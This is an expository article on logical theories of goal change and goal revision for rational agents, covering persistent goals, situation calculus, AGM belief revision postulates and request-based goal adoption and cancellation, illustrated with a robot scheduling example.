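# Logical theories of goal change and goal revision

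## What goal change is and how logic describes it

Logical theories of goal change are formal accounts of how an agent's goals should change when the agent learns something, receives a command, or has a command withdrawn. The agent can be a person or a program. Most of the work is in artificial intelligence, where researchers write an agent's beliefs and goals as logical formulas and prove what the agent must believe or pursue after each event. Many of the ideas come from the philosophy of action. Belief change has had a standard theory since 1985. Work on goal change came later, and Shapiro, Lespérance and Levesque could still remark in *Goal Change* (2005) that it had not received much attention. They were interested in it partly because people predict what others will do by attributing beliefs and goals to them, and a machine that does the same must update those attributions as the beliefs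 and goals change.

In an invented example, Ana asks a robot to be in the lab at three o'clock, and Ben asks it to be in the lobby at the same time. At the lab door, the robot reads a notice and concludes that the lab is locked. Then it tries the handle, the door opens, and the robot realizes it was wrong because the notice was a day old. Finally, Ana cancels her request.

Only the first of these events is easy to handle. When Ben speaks, the robot could refuse his request, drop Ana's, or keep both and pursue one. After the robot reads the notice, the lab goal looks pointless and the lobby could replace it. The open door makes the lab reachable again, but by then the robot may be halfway to the lobby. If the robot refused Ben's request earlier, a theory has to specify whether that request counts again when Ana cancels.

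### Desires, goals and intentions

The word "want" covers several states that these theories distinguish. A desire is something an agent wants, and desires may conflict with each other or be impossible to satisfy. A goal is a condition the agent wants to bring about, and theories differ on whether an agent's goals must be consistent and achievable. An intention is a goal or future action that the agent has committed to. *The role of goals in belief selection* (2009) repeats the philosopher Richmond Thomason's example of a traveller who would like a nap but intends to catch a plane, which rules out the nap. The traveller may still want the nap, but that desire no longer affects what the traveller does.

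Michael Bratman, the philosopher whose work most of this literature starts from, treats intentions as partial plans that the agent is committed to carrying out, and holds that they limit what the agent still has to think about. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) describes the roles he assigned to them. An intention poses a problem, since the agent must find a way to achieve it. It also acts as a "screen of admissibility" that rules out conflicting intentions. The agent keeps track of whether its attempts succeed, so that it can try again after a failure. For example, a robot committed to being in the lab at three looks for a route, and if one corridor is blocked, it looks for another. It does not take on Ben's conflicting request, at least while the commitment lasts.

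It is difficult to decide how long an agent should stay committed to a goal. In *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, Van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020) describe a household robot named Bobby that goes through three versions of its software. The first version drops whatever it is doing at each new order, so it never finishes anything. The second keeps its orders but puts each one off until just before the deadline, and it reaches the grocery store minutes after closing time. The third schedules its tasks but cannot reschedule them. After accepting three hours of cleaning at noon, it misses the shopping it had promised for two o'clock, which leaves the household without dinner.

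### When an agent may drop a goal

Logicians usually start with possible worlds when stating a rule for keeping and dropping goals. A possible world is a complete way things could be or could go. An accessibility relation links the agent's present state to the worlds that fit one of the agent's attitudes. The worlds accessible for belief are those compatible with everything the agent believes, and the agent believes a sentence exactly when it is true in all of them. A second relation can pick out the worlds that fit what the agent has chosen to pursue. This simple model idealises the agent as believing all the logical consequences of its beliefs, because any consequence of a sentence is true in every world where the sentence is true.

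Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque built the best-known theory of commitment on two such relations. In *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), they set out to describe a rational balance among an agent's beliefs, goals, actions and intentions. Each world in their theory is a whole course of events. They require that there always be at least one chosen world, so the robot cannot choose to be in both the lab and the lobby at three, because there is no world in which it is in both. They also require every chosen world to be one the agent believes possible, a condition known as realism. Under this condition, an agent can choose something without desiring it. If a walker believes that she will get wet, she gets wet in all the worlds she believes possible, and therefore in all her chosen worlds, so she counts as choosing to get wet.

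Commitment enters with the persistent goal. In the notation that Creel and colleagues reproduce, an agent x has a persistent goal that φ when three things hold together:

- x chooses that φ be true later: CHOOSE x (LATER φ);
- x believes that φ is not true now: BEL x ¬φ;
- before x stops choosing φ, x comes to believe either that φ is true or that φ will never be true.

The last clause lets the agent drop the goal only if the agent believes that it has been achieved or is impossible, even if that belief is wrong. The clause also solves most of the problem about the rain. If the forecast changes, the walker stops "choosing" to get wet without ever having believed that she was wet or that she never would be, so getting wet was not a persistent goal of hers. Creel and colleagues concede that a small part of the problem of side effects remains.

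The definition handles some parts of the illustration better than others. The robot keeps Ana's goal when Ben speaks, and may drop it on reading the notice, because it then believes that it cannot be in the lab at three. When the door turns out to be open, the definition does not require the robot to take the goal up again. Shapiro and Brewka, in *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs* (2007), later allowed that an agent might readopt a goal after finding that it was wrong to believe the goal impossible. The definition handles Ana's cancellation worst. Her change of mind neither achieves the goal nor makes it impossible, so a robot still holding the goal would go to the lab anyway. Rao and Georgeff, in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), describe this agent as "fanatically committed". They contrast it with Cohen and Levesque's relativized commitment, under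 which the agent may also drop the goal once it believes that some specified condition holds. For the robot, that condition could be that Ana no longer wants it there.

In 1992 Munindar Singh found another fault in Cohen and Levesque's theory, which Creel and colleagues describe and try to fix. The theory assumes that no agent keeps a goal for ever. Suppose the robot adopts the persistent goal that the lift be repaired, but does nothing about it. It must eventually drop the goal, and by definition it can do so only after believing that the lift is repaired or never will be. If it never believes the second, and is never wrong when it believes the first, it follows that the lift will be repaired, even though the robot does nothing to bring this about. Creel and colleagues therefore add the assumption that agents do not put off acting for ever. Singh also noticed that an agent in this theory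 cannot intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. An intention to act is a persistent goal of having just done the action, and an agent can have that goal only if it believes it has not just done the action. The proposed remedy is to tie each action to an expected result. A lumberjack who swings again, for example, intends a deeper cut, which is a different outcome. That seems right for this case, though it makes the theory of intention depend on how finely one describes outcomes.

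### Situations, actions and knowledge

Cohen and Levesque treat each world as a complete timeline, whereas the situation calculus, a logical language that several theories of goal change use instead, builds timelines one action at a time. *Ability and Knowing How in the Situation Calculus* (Lespérance, Levesque and colleagues, 2000) uses the constant S0 for the initial situation and the term do(a, s) for the situation that results when the agent performs action a in situation s. If a robot leaves a room and then tries a door handle, it ends up in do(tryHandle, do(leave, S0)), so the term for a situation also records the actions that led to it. Situations form a tree, with a branch for each action the agent might take. Facts that can differ between situations are called fluents, and each takes a situation as its last argument. For example, InLab(s) means that the robot is in the lab in s.

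Describing what actions change is easy enough. The trouble lies in describing everything they leave alone, since trying a handle does not move the robot, recolour the walls or switch off the lights. This is the frame problem. With 50 fluents and 20 actions, an author who wrote a separate axiom for each case of no effect would need something like a thousand. Raymond Reiter's solution is to write one successor state axiom for each fluent, a formula saying exactly when the fluent holds after any action, given what held before. Here is one for a building that consists of only a lab and a lobby, adapted from a two-room example in Shapiro, Pagnucco and colleagues, in *Iterated Belief Change in the Situation Calculus* (2000):

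InLab(do(a, s)) ≡ (¬InLab(s) ∧ a = leave) ∨ (InLab(s) ∧ a ≠ leave)

The robot is in the lab after an action if and only if it was in the lobby and left, or was in the lab and did anything other than leave. Fifty such axioms, plus one for each action specifying when that action is possible, replace the thousand. Requests and cancellations can be actions too, so the same kind of axiom can describe how goals change.

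Another fluent, K, represents knowledge. K(s′, s) means that in situation s the agent thinks s′ might be the actual situation. The agent knows a sentence in s when the sentence is true in every such s′. Under K's successor state axiom, the situations the agent thinks possible after an action a are those that result from doing a in the situations it thought possible before, minus any that disagree with what it has just sensed or been told. If the robot senses that the lab light is on, it discards every alternative in which the light is off.

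Alternatives drop out and none comes back, so knowledge in this setting can only grow. When the robot walks out of the lobby, it stops knowing that it is there because the world has changed, but it never has to retract anything it knew about how things were. In their work on goals, Shapiro, Lespérance and Levesque also require knowledge to be true. The actual situation is always among the alternatives, and an agent can inform another only of what it knows. Under those axioms, the fourth event of the illustration cannot happen, because nobody could have known that an open lab was locked.

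A logic can represent mistaken beliefs only if the actual situation can be missing from the alternatives. But then a surprise can leave no alternatives at all. If the robot believes the lab is locked, the lab is locked in every alternative, so the handle turning rules them all out. With no alternatives left, every sentence is trivially true in all of them, so the robot now believes everything, including that the lab is both locked and open.

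Shapiro, Pagnucco and colleagues avoid this by giving each initial situation a plausibility number, lower numbers being more plausible, and by letting belief depend only on the most plausible situations still in play. The illustration needs three levels:

| Plausibility number | Notice on the door | Lab |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | open |
| 1 | yes | locked |
| 2 | yes, out of date | open |

At first the robot believes that the lab is open. Reading the notice removes level 0, so the robot believes that the lab is locked. Trying the handle removes level 1, so it believes again that the lab is open. It also believes that it used to think otherwise and was wrong, a result that has been proved in general for discoveries made by sensing. The level numbers never change. This approach is simple, but it assumes that sensors do not err, and it never restores a discarded situation. The example has the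 robot read a notice because, if it had sensed the lock directly, no later observation could have made it believe again that the lab was open.

### Expansion, contraction and revision

The standard theory of belief revision describes how a body of beliefs should absorb one input, without representing actions or time. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published it in 1985, and it is called AGM after their initials. They represent an agent's beliefs by a belief set B, a set of sentences that contains all its own logical consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes three operations on this set. Expansion, B + p, adds the sentence p and removes nothing. Contraction, B ÷ p, removes p and whatever else must go so that p no longer follows. Revision, B ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever conflicts with it. The Levi identity,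 named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, defines revision by p as contraction by the negation of p followed by expansion by p.

AGM proposes postulates, which are conditions that every rational belief change should satisfy, but it does not specify which beliefs to give up. The first six postulates in the table govern revision and the last governs contraction. Cn(X) is the set of all logical consequences of X.

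| Postulate | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | B ∗ p = Cn(B ∗ p) | The agent believes whatever follows from its new beliefs. |
| Success | p ∈ B ∗ p | The agent accepts the input. |
| Inclusion | B ∗ p ⊆ B + p | Nothing comes in beyond the input, the old beliefs and what they imply together. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ B, then B ∗ p = B + p | An input that contradicts nothing costs nothing. |
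| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is B ∗ p | A consistent input never leaves the agent with a contradiction. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, B ∗ p = B ∗ q | Wording makes no difference. |
| Recovery | B ⊆ (B ÷ p) + p | If the agent removes p and then puts it back, every old belief returns. |

Contraction has its own versions of five of the other postulates. Closure and extensionality are unchanged. Success requires that p no longer be believed, unless p is a logical truth, which cannot be removed. Inclusion requires that contraction add no beliefs. Vacuity requires that contracting by p change nothing if p was not believed.

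Success and recovery draw most of the criticism. Success requires the agent to accept every input, but some inputs are so implausible that a sensible agent might refuse them. Recovery is meant to prevent needless losses and looks harmless in simple cases, but the encyclopedia gives a counterexample. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then hears that the book is a novel and gives up the belief that she had any child. Later a reliable source reports that she did have a child. Recovery then restores the beliefs in both the son and the daughter, even though the novel was the only source for them. Recovery fails if the agent is modeled by a belief base, which lists only the beliefs it holds independently, instead of by the full set of their consequences. There is a separate dispute over whether postulates made for belief suit goals at all.

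Shapiro, Pagnucco and colleagues prove that the plausibility model from the situation calculus satisfies the AGM postulates of closure, success, inclusion, vacuity and extensionality. It does not satisfy consistency, because an input can be consistent in itself and still be false in every situation still accessible to the agent.

### From postulates to a ranking of worlds

Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon showed in 1991 that an agent who obeys the AGM postulates for revision behaves as if it ranked possible worlds by plausibility and always moved to the most plausible ones that fit the new information. An example with three worlds shows how the ranking follows from the postulates. In w1 the lab is open, in w2 it is locked and a porter has the key, and in w3 it is locked and nobody has the key. The robot believes the lab is open, so only w1 fits its beliefs.

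The method is to take the worlds two at a time and ask what the robot would believe if it learned only that one of the two was actual. The news "w1 or w2" contradicts nothing that the robot believes, so by vacuity it adds the news and still believes that w1 is actual. That ranks w1 ahead of w2, and the same reasoning ranks w1 ahead of w3. The news "w2 or w3" amounts to "the lab is locked". By success, the robot must now give up w1, and by consistency it must keep at least one of w2 and w3. The postulates don't determine which of them it keeps. If the robot would expect the porter to have the key, it keeps only w2, and w2 ranks ahead of w3. If it would keep both, they tie. A ranking that allows ties is a preorder, and this one is total because the method compares every pair.

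The construction also works in reverse, starting from the order w1, w2, w3 and defining revision by a sentence as moving to the highest-ranked worlds where that sentence is true. When the robot is told that the lab is locked, it moves to w2. Success holds because the robot only picks worlds where the news is true, and consistency holds because a finite, non-empty set of ranked worlds always has a highest-ranked member. Vacuity holds because the worlds that fit the robot's present beliefs rank highest, and extensionality holds because equivalent sentences are true in the same worlds. A representation theorem is a two-way result of this kind, showing that the operators that satisfy certain postulates are exactly those built in a certain way.

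The full theorem needs two supplementary postulates about conjunctions. Together they require, roughly, that learning p and q at once should produce the same beliefs as learning p and then adding q, provided q is compatible with the result of the first step. Without them, the robot might prefer w2 to w3, w3 to w4, and w4 to w2, where all three worlds lie outside its beliefs. No world would then be best when it learned that one of the three was actual. Katsuno and Mendelzon proved their result for propositional logic with a finite vocabulary. Sauerwald and colleagues (2021) have since generalised the approach to every logic with a classical semantics of models.

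In contraction, the robot stops believing that the lab is open by keeping w1 and adding w2, the best-ranked world in which the lab is not open. It now has no opinion about whether the lab is open, but it still believes that the porter has the key if the lab is locked. Expanding by "the lab is open" removes w2 and leaves only w1, which restores the robot's original beliefs. Recovery holds in every such case because contraction by p adds only worlds where p is false, and expansion by p removes exactly those worlds.

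The ranking applies to one belief set and covers one change. When the robot has moved to w2 and then finds the door open, it needs a ranking that starts from w2, and the postulates in the table do not specify how the new ranking should relate to the old one. In 2000 Shapiro, Pagnucco and colleagues addressed this by keeping the plausibility numbers fixed. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl, whose postulates for repeated revision they discuss, let the ranking change with each new piece of information, so a world that the agent has come to consider less plausible can become more plausible again.

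## Goals that last until the request for them is cancelled

An agent can decide which goals to give up by keeping track of who requested each one, without ranking worlds. In Shapiro and colleagues' 2005 account, an agent adopts any goal someone requests, unless it conflicts with a goal the agent already has. The agent keeps the goal until the requester withdraws the request. The journal version, *Goal Change in the Situation Calculus* (Shapiro, Lespérance and Levesque, 2007), revised the axioms.

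This policy is reasonable when the agent works for someone else. Ana can plan on the robot being in the lab at three only if it does not reconsider every time somebody speaks to it. She also knows best whether her request still matters. Her cancellation is what ends the goal under this policy, whereas under Cohen and Levesque's definition the robot would keep the goal after she cancelled.

### What the agent wants and what it knows

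The account starts from an accessibility relation, W. With the agent's name omitted, W(s′, s) means that in situation s, the agent considers s′ a situation in which everything it wants is true. If the agent wants to be a millionaire, it is a millionaire in every s′ that W links to s. These situations may be far in the future, whereas the knowledge relation K links only situations with the same history of actions.

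Goals concern the future, so a goal is true or false over a path. Cohen and Levesque used endless timelines. Shapiro and colleagues use finite paths, each given by a pair of situations, here written *now* and *end*. The notation now ≼ end means that *end* is either *now* or a situation that some sequence of actions leads to from *now*. Because the term for a situation records its whole history, the pair fixes everything that happens in between. For example, *The Cognitive Agents Specification Language and Verification Environment for Multiagent Systems* (Shapiro, Lespérance and Levesque 2002) writes the goal of growing richer as TotalAssets(end) > TotalAssets(now).

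W takes no account of what the agent knows, so by itself it may pick out futures that can no longer come about. The definition of a goal therefore combines it with K:

Goal(ψ, s) ≝ ∀now, end [W(end, s) ∧ K(now, s) ∧ now ≼ end → ψ[now, end]]

The agent has the goal ψ if ψ is true on all of its wanted paths, which are the paths that lead from a situation the agent thinks might be the present one to a situation that W picks out. In the robot's case, we only need to sort paths by whether the robot is in the lab, the lobby or the corridor at three. Before anyone makes a request, the robot's wanted paths include all three kinds, so it has no goal about where to be at three.

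The definition has an awkward consequence. An agent that wants two things together also counts as wanting each of them, since both are true on every wanted path. Suppose an agent wants to be holding a bomb and wants the bomb to be defused. Holding the bomb is then one of its goals, and if it worked on its goals one at a time, it might pick up a live bomb. Kurt Konolige and Martha Pollack had pointed out the same problem for intentions. Following them, Shapiro and colleagues define an "only goal", a formula that is true on all the wanted paths and on no others:

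OGoal(ψ, s) ≝ ∀now, end [K(now, s) ∧ now ≼ end → (W(end, s) ≡ ψ[now, end])]

"The agent is holding the bomb and the bomb is defused" is an only goal if the agent wants nothing else. "The agent is holding the bomb" is not an only goal, because it is also true on paths the agent does not want, where the bomb is live.

### How a request adds a goal

W changes only when somebody makes a request or cancels one. Its successor state axiom has the same shape as the axiom for InLab:

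W(s′, do(a, s)) ≡ W⁺(a, s′, s) ∨ (W(s′, s) ∧ ¬W⁻(a, s′, s))

After action a, W picks out s′ if a brings s′ in, or if W picked out s′ before and a does not take it out. A request only takes situations out. If a is REQUEST(r, ψ), where r is the person asking, then:

W⁻(a, s′, s) ≡ ¬Goal(¬ψ, s) ∧ ∃now [K(now, s) ∧ now ≼ s′ ∧ ¬ψ[do(a, now), s′]]

The first condition tests for conflict. If the agent already has the goal that ψ be false, the request removes nothing. Otherwise it removes every path on which ψ is false. The path starts at do(a, now), just after the request, because some goals refer to the present moment. Suppose Ana asks the robot to fetch coffee as its next action. If the path started one step earlier, the next action on it would be her request.

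The test also detects indirect conflicts. After Ana's request, the robot is in the lab at three on every wanted path. It therefore has the goal of not being in the lobby at three, even though nobody told it to stay out, and it refuses Ben's request. It also refuses any request that it knows it cannot fulfil, because the requested outcome is false on every path open to it. Without the test, Ana's request would remove every path except the lab paths, and Ben's would then remove those. No wanted paths would be left, so by the definition every formula would be a goal.

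Shapiro and colleagues describe these agents as maximally cooperative because they refuse a request only when there is a conflict. The axioms treat all requesters alike, although the authors suggest that an owner's request might one day override someone else's. De Giacomo and Lespérance later drew on a model from behavioural science in *Goal Formation through Interaction in the Situation Calculus* to allow more varied relations between agents.

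The theorem on expansion states that an agent without a conflicting goal adopts what it is asked:

¬Goal(¬ψ, s) → Goal(ψ, do(REQUEST(r, ψ), s))

The proof uses the fact that every situation the agent thinks possible after the request has the form do(a, now), where the agent thought *now* possible before it. Among the paths that start in these situations, the request has removed every one on which ψ is false, so ψ is true on all the wanted paths that remain. A companion theorem covers the case where ψ is the agent's only goal. If the agent is asked for ψ′, ψ′ conflicts with nothing, and the agent knows that the request itself does not affect whether ψ is true, then its only goal becomes ψ ∧ ψ′.

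Once adopted, a goal ψ survives any action that is not a cancellation, provided the agent knows that the action does not make ψ false. Shapiro, Lespérance and Levesque prove this in two steps in a chapter of *Specification and Verification of Multi-agent Systems*, edited by Dastani, Hindriks and Meyer (2010). First, after any action other than a cancellation, the agent still has the goal that ψ be true of the path as counted from the previous situation. Second, if the agent also knows that the action does not make ψ false, it has the goal that ψ be true of the path as counted from the new situation. The change of starting point does not affect the goal of being in the lab at three, as long as three o'clock is still to come, but it does affect the goal of fetching coffee next. After the robot fetches the coffee, that action comes next on every wanted path as counted from the previous situation,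 but the robot has no goal of fetching a second cup from the new one.

### How a cancellation removes a goal

The action CANCELREQUEST(r, ψ) is possible only if r has already requested ψ, so Ben cannot cancel Ana's request. A cancellation brings paths back. In the 2005 axioms, it restores s′ if there is an earlier situation s₁ such that:

- W picked out s′ in s₁;
- the next action after s₁ was the request that r is now cancelling;
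- no action since that request satisfies W⁻ for s′.

Cancelling a request returns W to its state just before that request and then reapplies the later ones. Suppose that after Ana asked for the lab, Cara asked the robot to carry a parcel all day. When Ana cancels, the robot again wants the lobby and corridor paths on which it carries the parcel, but not those on which it leaves the parcel behind. An AGM contraction needs some way of choosing which beliefs to give up, whereas the history of requests determines the result of a cancellation.

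The theorem on cancellation covers the case where ψ is the agent's only goal when r requests ψ′, and r later cancels that request. After the cancellation, ψ is again the agent's only goal, provided that r requested ψ′ just once and that nobody made or cancelled any other request in between. The theorem also requires that no action ever change whether ψ is true. The authors adopted this condition to simplify the proof and say they could weaken it.

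The ban on other requests matters more. Shapiro and colleagues explain cancellation as working out what W would have been if the request had never happened, but their definition does not quite do that. It applies W⁻ to each later request in the situation where that request was actually made, with the goals the agent had then. If the agent refused a later request because of the one now cancelled, the definition still treats it as refused.

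### Knowing one's own goals

The robot can tell Ana that it has adopted her goal only if it knows that it has. Positive introspection means that whenever an agent has a goal, it knows that it does, and negative introspection means that whenever it lacks a goal, it knows that too. Neither property follows from the definition of a goal.

Positive introspection holds if K is transitive and the following condition, cross-transitivity, connects K with W:

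K(s₁, s) ∧ K(s₂, s₁) ∧ W(s₃, s₁) ∧ s₂ ≼ s₃ → W(s₃, s)

To see why, suppose the robot has the goal ψ in s, and take any situation s₁ it thinks might be the present one. Any wanted path in s₁ starts from a situation s₂ that the robot thinks possible in s₁. By transitivity it also thinks s₂ possible in s, and by the condition the path is also a wanted path in s, so ψ is true on it. The robot therefore has the goal ψ in every situation it thinks might be the present one, which means it knows that it has the goal.

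Negative introspection needs a matching pair of conditions. K must be Euclidean, meaning that if the agent thinks two situations possible, then in either one it would think the other possible. Also, if the agent wants a path that starts from a situation it thinks possible, it must want that path in every situation it thinks possible. Together, these conditions mean that the agent wants the same futures in all the situations it cannot tell apart.

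If the conditions hold in the initial situations, they hold after every sequence of actions that the agents can carry out. This result depends on the strong assumption that every agent is aware of every action, including requests addressed to others. If the robot could miss a request, it might be unsure whether Ana had made one, and then it could also be unsure of its own goals.

### Scheduling meetings

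The main application is a system for arranging meetings, specified in the programming language ConGolog. Each person has a personal agent that manages their schedule. An organizer agent, acting for the person who will chair the meeting, asks every participant's personal agent to adopt the goal that its owner attend during a given period. A personal agent adopts the goal unless it has already scheduled a conflicting meeting, and tells the organizer whether it has done so. The organizer waits until it knows whether anyone has declined. If someone has, it cancels the request with all the participants, including those who declined. Cancelling a refused request is harmless because the request removed no paths that would need restoring.

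In the 2002 paper's example, one organizer wants User 1 and User 3 to meet from 12:00 to 2:00, and another wants User 2 and User 3 to meet from 1:30 to 2:45. The meetings overlap, so the outcome depends on which organizer gets User 3's agreement. If the first organizer does, User 3's agent declines the later meeting, and the second organizer cancels its request to User 2, which frees User 2's time.

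Cancellation is useful here because it releases people from meetings that will not take place, but the system can still miss a meeting that was possible. Suppose User 1 already has a lunch appointment. The first organizer gets User 3's agreement, then learns that User 1 has declined, and cancels. If the second organizer asked User 3 before that cancellation, User 3 will have declined and the second organizer will have cancelled its own request. Neither meeting takes place, although the second is now possible.

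Parts of the framework were checked with PVS, a program for constructing and checking formal proofs. The 2002 paper proves that any program without open-ended loops, including the organizers, terminates. Here "terminates" means that the program has no infinite execution, so an organizer stuck waiting for a reply would count as having terminated. The 2010 chapter reports a formal proof that some run of the whole meeting system ends. The proof does not establish whether other runs end or whether the right meetings get scheduled.

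The work in PVS also exposed an inconsistency in the axioms of the 2002 system. REQUEST and INFORM take formulas as arguments, and that system represented a formula as a predicate on situations, which amounts to a set of situations. As the chapter explains, there are always more sets of situations than situations. But if every set gives a different INFORM action, and every action leads from the initial situation to a different new one, there must be at least as many situations as sets. The chapter therefore returns to encoding formulas as terms of the language.

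### The robot under the 2005 axioms

Ana's request leaves only the lab paths. When Ben asks for the lobby, the robot has the goal of not being there at three, so it refuses and W does not change. If Ana then cancels her request, the lobby and corridor paths come back. Ben's request does not remove the corridor and lab paths, because it conflicted with the robot's goal when he made it. The robot ends up with no goal about three o'clock, and Ben has to ask again. If Ana had never made her request, the robot would be on its way to the lobby.

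The locked door causes a worse problem. Knowledge in this framework is always true, so suppose that the lab really is locked until four and someone who knows this tells the robot. The robot stops thinking it possible that the lab is open. W still picks out futures in which the robot is in the lab at three, but none of them can be reached from a situation that the robot still thinks possible. With no wanted paths left, every formula counts as a goal. The robot now has the goal of being in the lab, of being in the lobby and of being in neither. It also refuses every request, because it already has the opposite as a goal, so it would refuse Ben's request for the lobby however often he repeated it. The theorem on persistence does not prevent this, because the news is not a cancellation and the lab goal survives it along with all the others.

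Ana can fix this by cancelling her request, which brings back paths that the robot still thinks possible. If she has gone home and can't cancel, the robot is stuck. Had the robot learned about the lock before Ana spoke, it would have recognized her request as impossible, refused it and remained free to accept Ben's. A missed deadline has the same effect as the lock. If the robot knows at three that it is still in the corridor, it has no remaining path on which it was in the lab at three. *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs* criticizes the framework for keeping goals that the agent believes impossible, and extends it so that the agent drops them.

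These axioms cannot express the last part of the illustration, in which the robot finds that it was wrong about the lock. Replacing knowledge with revisable belief would not be enough by itself, because a request removes only paths that start from situations the agent thinks possible at the time. If the robot later came to accept a situation that it had ruled out when Ana made her request, the request would have removed none of the paths from that situation, and the robot could lose her goal without anyone cancelling it.

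### Repeated and overlapping requests

Shapiro and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their treatment of cancellation. The agent can give up a goal only when somebody cancels a request for it, so nobody can remove a goal the agent started with. The definition of W⁺ refers to a whole sequence of past situations, which makes proofs about it awkward and often requires induction. The definition also works properly only if each cancellation matches a single request. Suppose Ana asks for the lab twice and then cancels. If the cancellation applies to her first request, the second still removes the lobby and corridor paths, and if it applies to the second, the first had already removed them. Either way, no paths are restored and the robot goes to the lab.

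The 2005 axioms also fail in a case where nobody repeats a request. Suppose the robot starts with no goals, Ana asks it to charge its battery, and Ben asks it to water the plants. The two tasks are compatible, so the robot accepts both. Ben then cancels his request, and later Ana cancels hers. The table shows the result of applying the axioms at each step.

| Event | Paths the robot wants afterwards |
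|---|---|
| Start | both tasks, charging only, watering only, neither |
| Ana asks for charging | both tasks, charging only |
| Ben asks for watering | both tasks |
| Ben cancels | both tasks, charging only |
| Ana cancels | both tasks, charging only, watering only |

Both requests are gone, but the paths on which the robot does neither task have not returned. The robot still has the goal of charging its battery or watering the plants, which nobody requested. This happens because, when Ana cancels, the third condition for restoring a path still counts Ben's withdrawn request. Cancelling in the other order gives the same result. The theorem on cancellation does not cover this case, since it allows no other requests or cancellations in between. In the meeting system, a personal agent that had accepted a morning meeting and an afternoon meeting would, after both were cancelled, still have the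 goal that its owner attend one or the other. It would therefore refuse an all-day meeting even though the day was free.

The 2007 version replaces the search through past situations with a record that the agent carries forward. As *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs* restates it, REQUESTED(ψ, s′, s) means that in s there is an outstanding request for ψ, which the agent has adopted and which excludes s′. A request adds entries to this record, a cancellation deletes the entries for its goal, and every other action leaves the record alone. W then has a one-line definition:

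W(s′, s) ≝ ∀ψ ¬REQUESTED(ψ, s′, s)

The agent wants a situation unless an outstanding request excludes it. Once Ben and Ana have both cancelled their requests, the record is empty and the agent again wants all four kinds of path. If Ana requests the same thing twice, one cancellation deletes the entries from both requests.

The record lists goals but not who requested them, so one person can cancel a goal that another still wants. Suppose Ana and then Ben ask for the robot to be in the lab. When Ana cancels, she deletes the only entries for that goal, and the robot drops it. The 2005 axioms would have kept the goal, because Ben's later request would have removed the other paths again. Adding an argument for the requester would prevent the loss. It would not help Ben with the lobby, because the record contains only requests that the robot adopted, and the robot never adopted his.

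## Goals ranked by priority and chosen afresh after every event

Ben's request went unmet because the robot discarded it. If the robot had kept the request while busy with Ana's, it could have gone to the lobby once she cancelled. An agent that follows this policy stores all its goals, including those it cannot pursue at the moment, and decides after each event which to pursue.

### Selecting from the requests on record

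In *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs*, Shapiro and Brewka apply this policy to requests. They replace the knowledge relation K with a belief relation B, where B(s′, s) means that in s the agent believes s′ might be the present situation. The agent can be mistaken, but it always considers at least one situation possible. The theory allows different accounts of belief change. For example, B could pick out the most plausible situations in the model that Shapiro, Pagnucco and colleagues proposed.

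The agent still keeps the record REQUESTED, which lists the situations that each request excludes. The record must now include conflicting requests, because otherwise the agent would have nothing to choose among. The axiom for the record therefore omits the earlier test for conflict, although the accompanying text still describes that test.

A set of requests α is consistent with the agent's beliefs if there is at least one path, starting from a situation the agent believes possible, that no request in α excludes:

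BCons(α, s) ≝ ∃now, end [B(now, s) ∧ now ≼ end ∧ ∀ψ ∈ α ¬REQUESTED(ψ, end, s)]

Testing the whole set of goals together can reveal conflicts that separate tests of each goal would not. Suppose three people each ask the robot to run a one-hour errand, and its battery lasts two hours. The robot can run any two of the errands but not all three, so the conflict appears only when the theory compares all three goals together with the robot's beliefs.

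The agent chooses among its requests with the help of a priority ranking:

1. It sorts the requests, with the highest priority first.
2. It starts with an empty selection.
3. It goes down the list and adds each request that is consistent with its beliefs and with the requests already selected. It skips the others.

The agent's goals are the formulas that are true on every path that starts from a situation it believes possible and that all the selected requests allow. The agent can't add any skipped request to its selection, because each one conflicts with the requests selected before it. However, the agent may satisfy fewer requests than it could. If the top errand takes two hours and the other two take one hour each, the robot runs the long errand and skips both short ones.

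Some goals clearly should not be sacrificed for any number of lesser ones. Khan (2018), in *Rational Agents*, gives the example of a space agent that must keep its craft from exploding. Such strict priority is harder to defend for errands, and a ranking of single requests cannot express that two small favours together outweigh a larger one.

The ranking can put emergencies first. It can also make the robot favour Ana's requests over Ben's, but only if they ask for different things, because it ranks formulas and not the people who make the requests.

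### Consistency, impossible goals and new requests

The first of three main results that Shapiro and Brewka prove is that the agent's goals are always consistent. The empty selection is consistent because the agent always believes some situation is possible, and the agent adds a request only if at least one path remains. This result rules out the trouble that news of the locked lab caused under the 2005 axioms.

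The second result concerns achievement goals, which are goals that something be true eventually. If the agent believes that ψ will never come about, it does not have the goal that ψ eventually come about:

Bel(¬Ev(ψ), s) → ¬Goal(Ev(ψ), s)

This follows from the first result. At least one wanted path starts from a situation the agent believes possible, and ψ never comes about on that path. So if an event convinces the agent that a goal is impossible, the agent stops pursuing it at once, though the request stays on record.

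The third result is that an agent adopts a new request if the request is consistent with its beliefs and strictly outranks every other request on record, and if hearing it opens up no new possibilities. The last condition means that every situation the agent believes possible afterwards must result from making the request in a situation it believed possible before. The theorem does not cover lower-ranked requests, whose adoption depends on the requests ranked above them.

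### Taking up a goal again

Because the request stays on record, the agent can return to a goal after finding that it was wrong to think the goal impossible. Bell and Huang had already tested an agent's goals as a group against its beliefs, but Shapiro and Brewka knew of no earlier theory that allowed for this kind of return. With Ana's request ranked above Ben's, the robot should behave as follows:

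| Event | Requests on record | Does the robot believe it can be in the lab at three? | Goal for three o'clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana asks for the lab | lab | yes | lab |
| Ben asks for the lobby | lab, lobby | yes | lab |
| The robot reads the notice | lab, lobby | no | lobby |
| The door opens | lab, lobby | yes | lab |
| Ana cancels | lobby | yes | lobby |

Ben does not have to ask again, and Ana does not have to cancel a request that the robot cannot fulfil. The robot returns to the lab goal by itself when it finds the notice was out of date.

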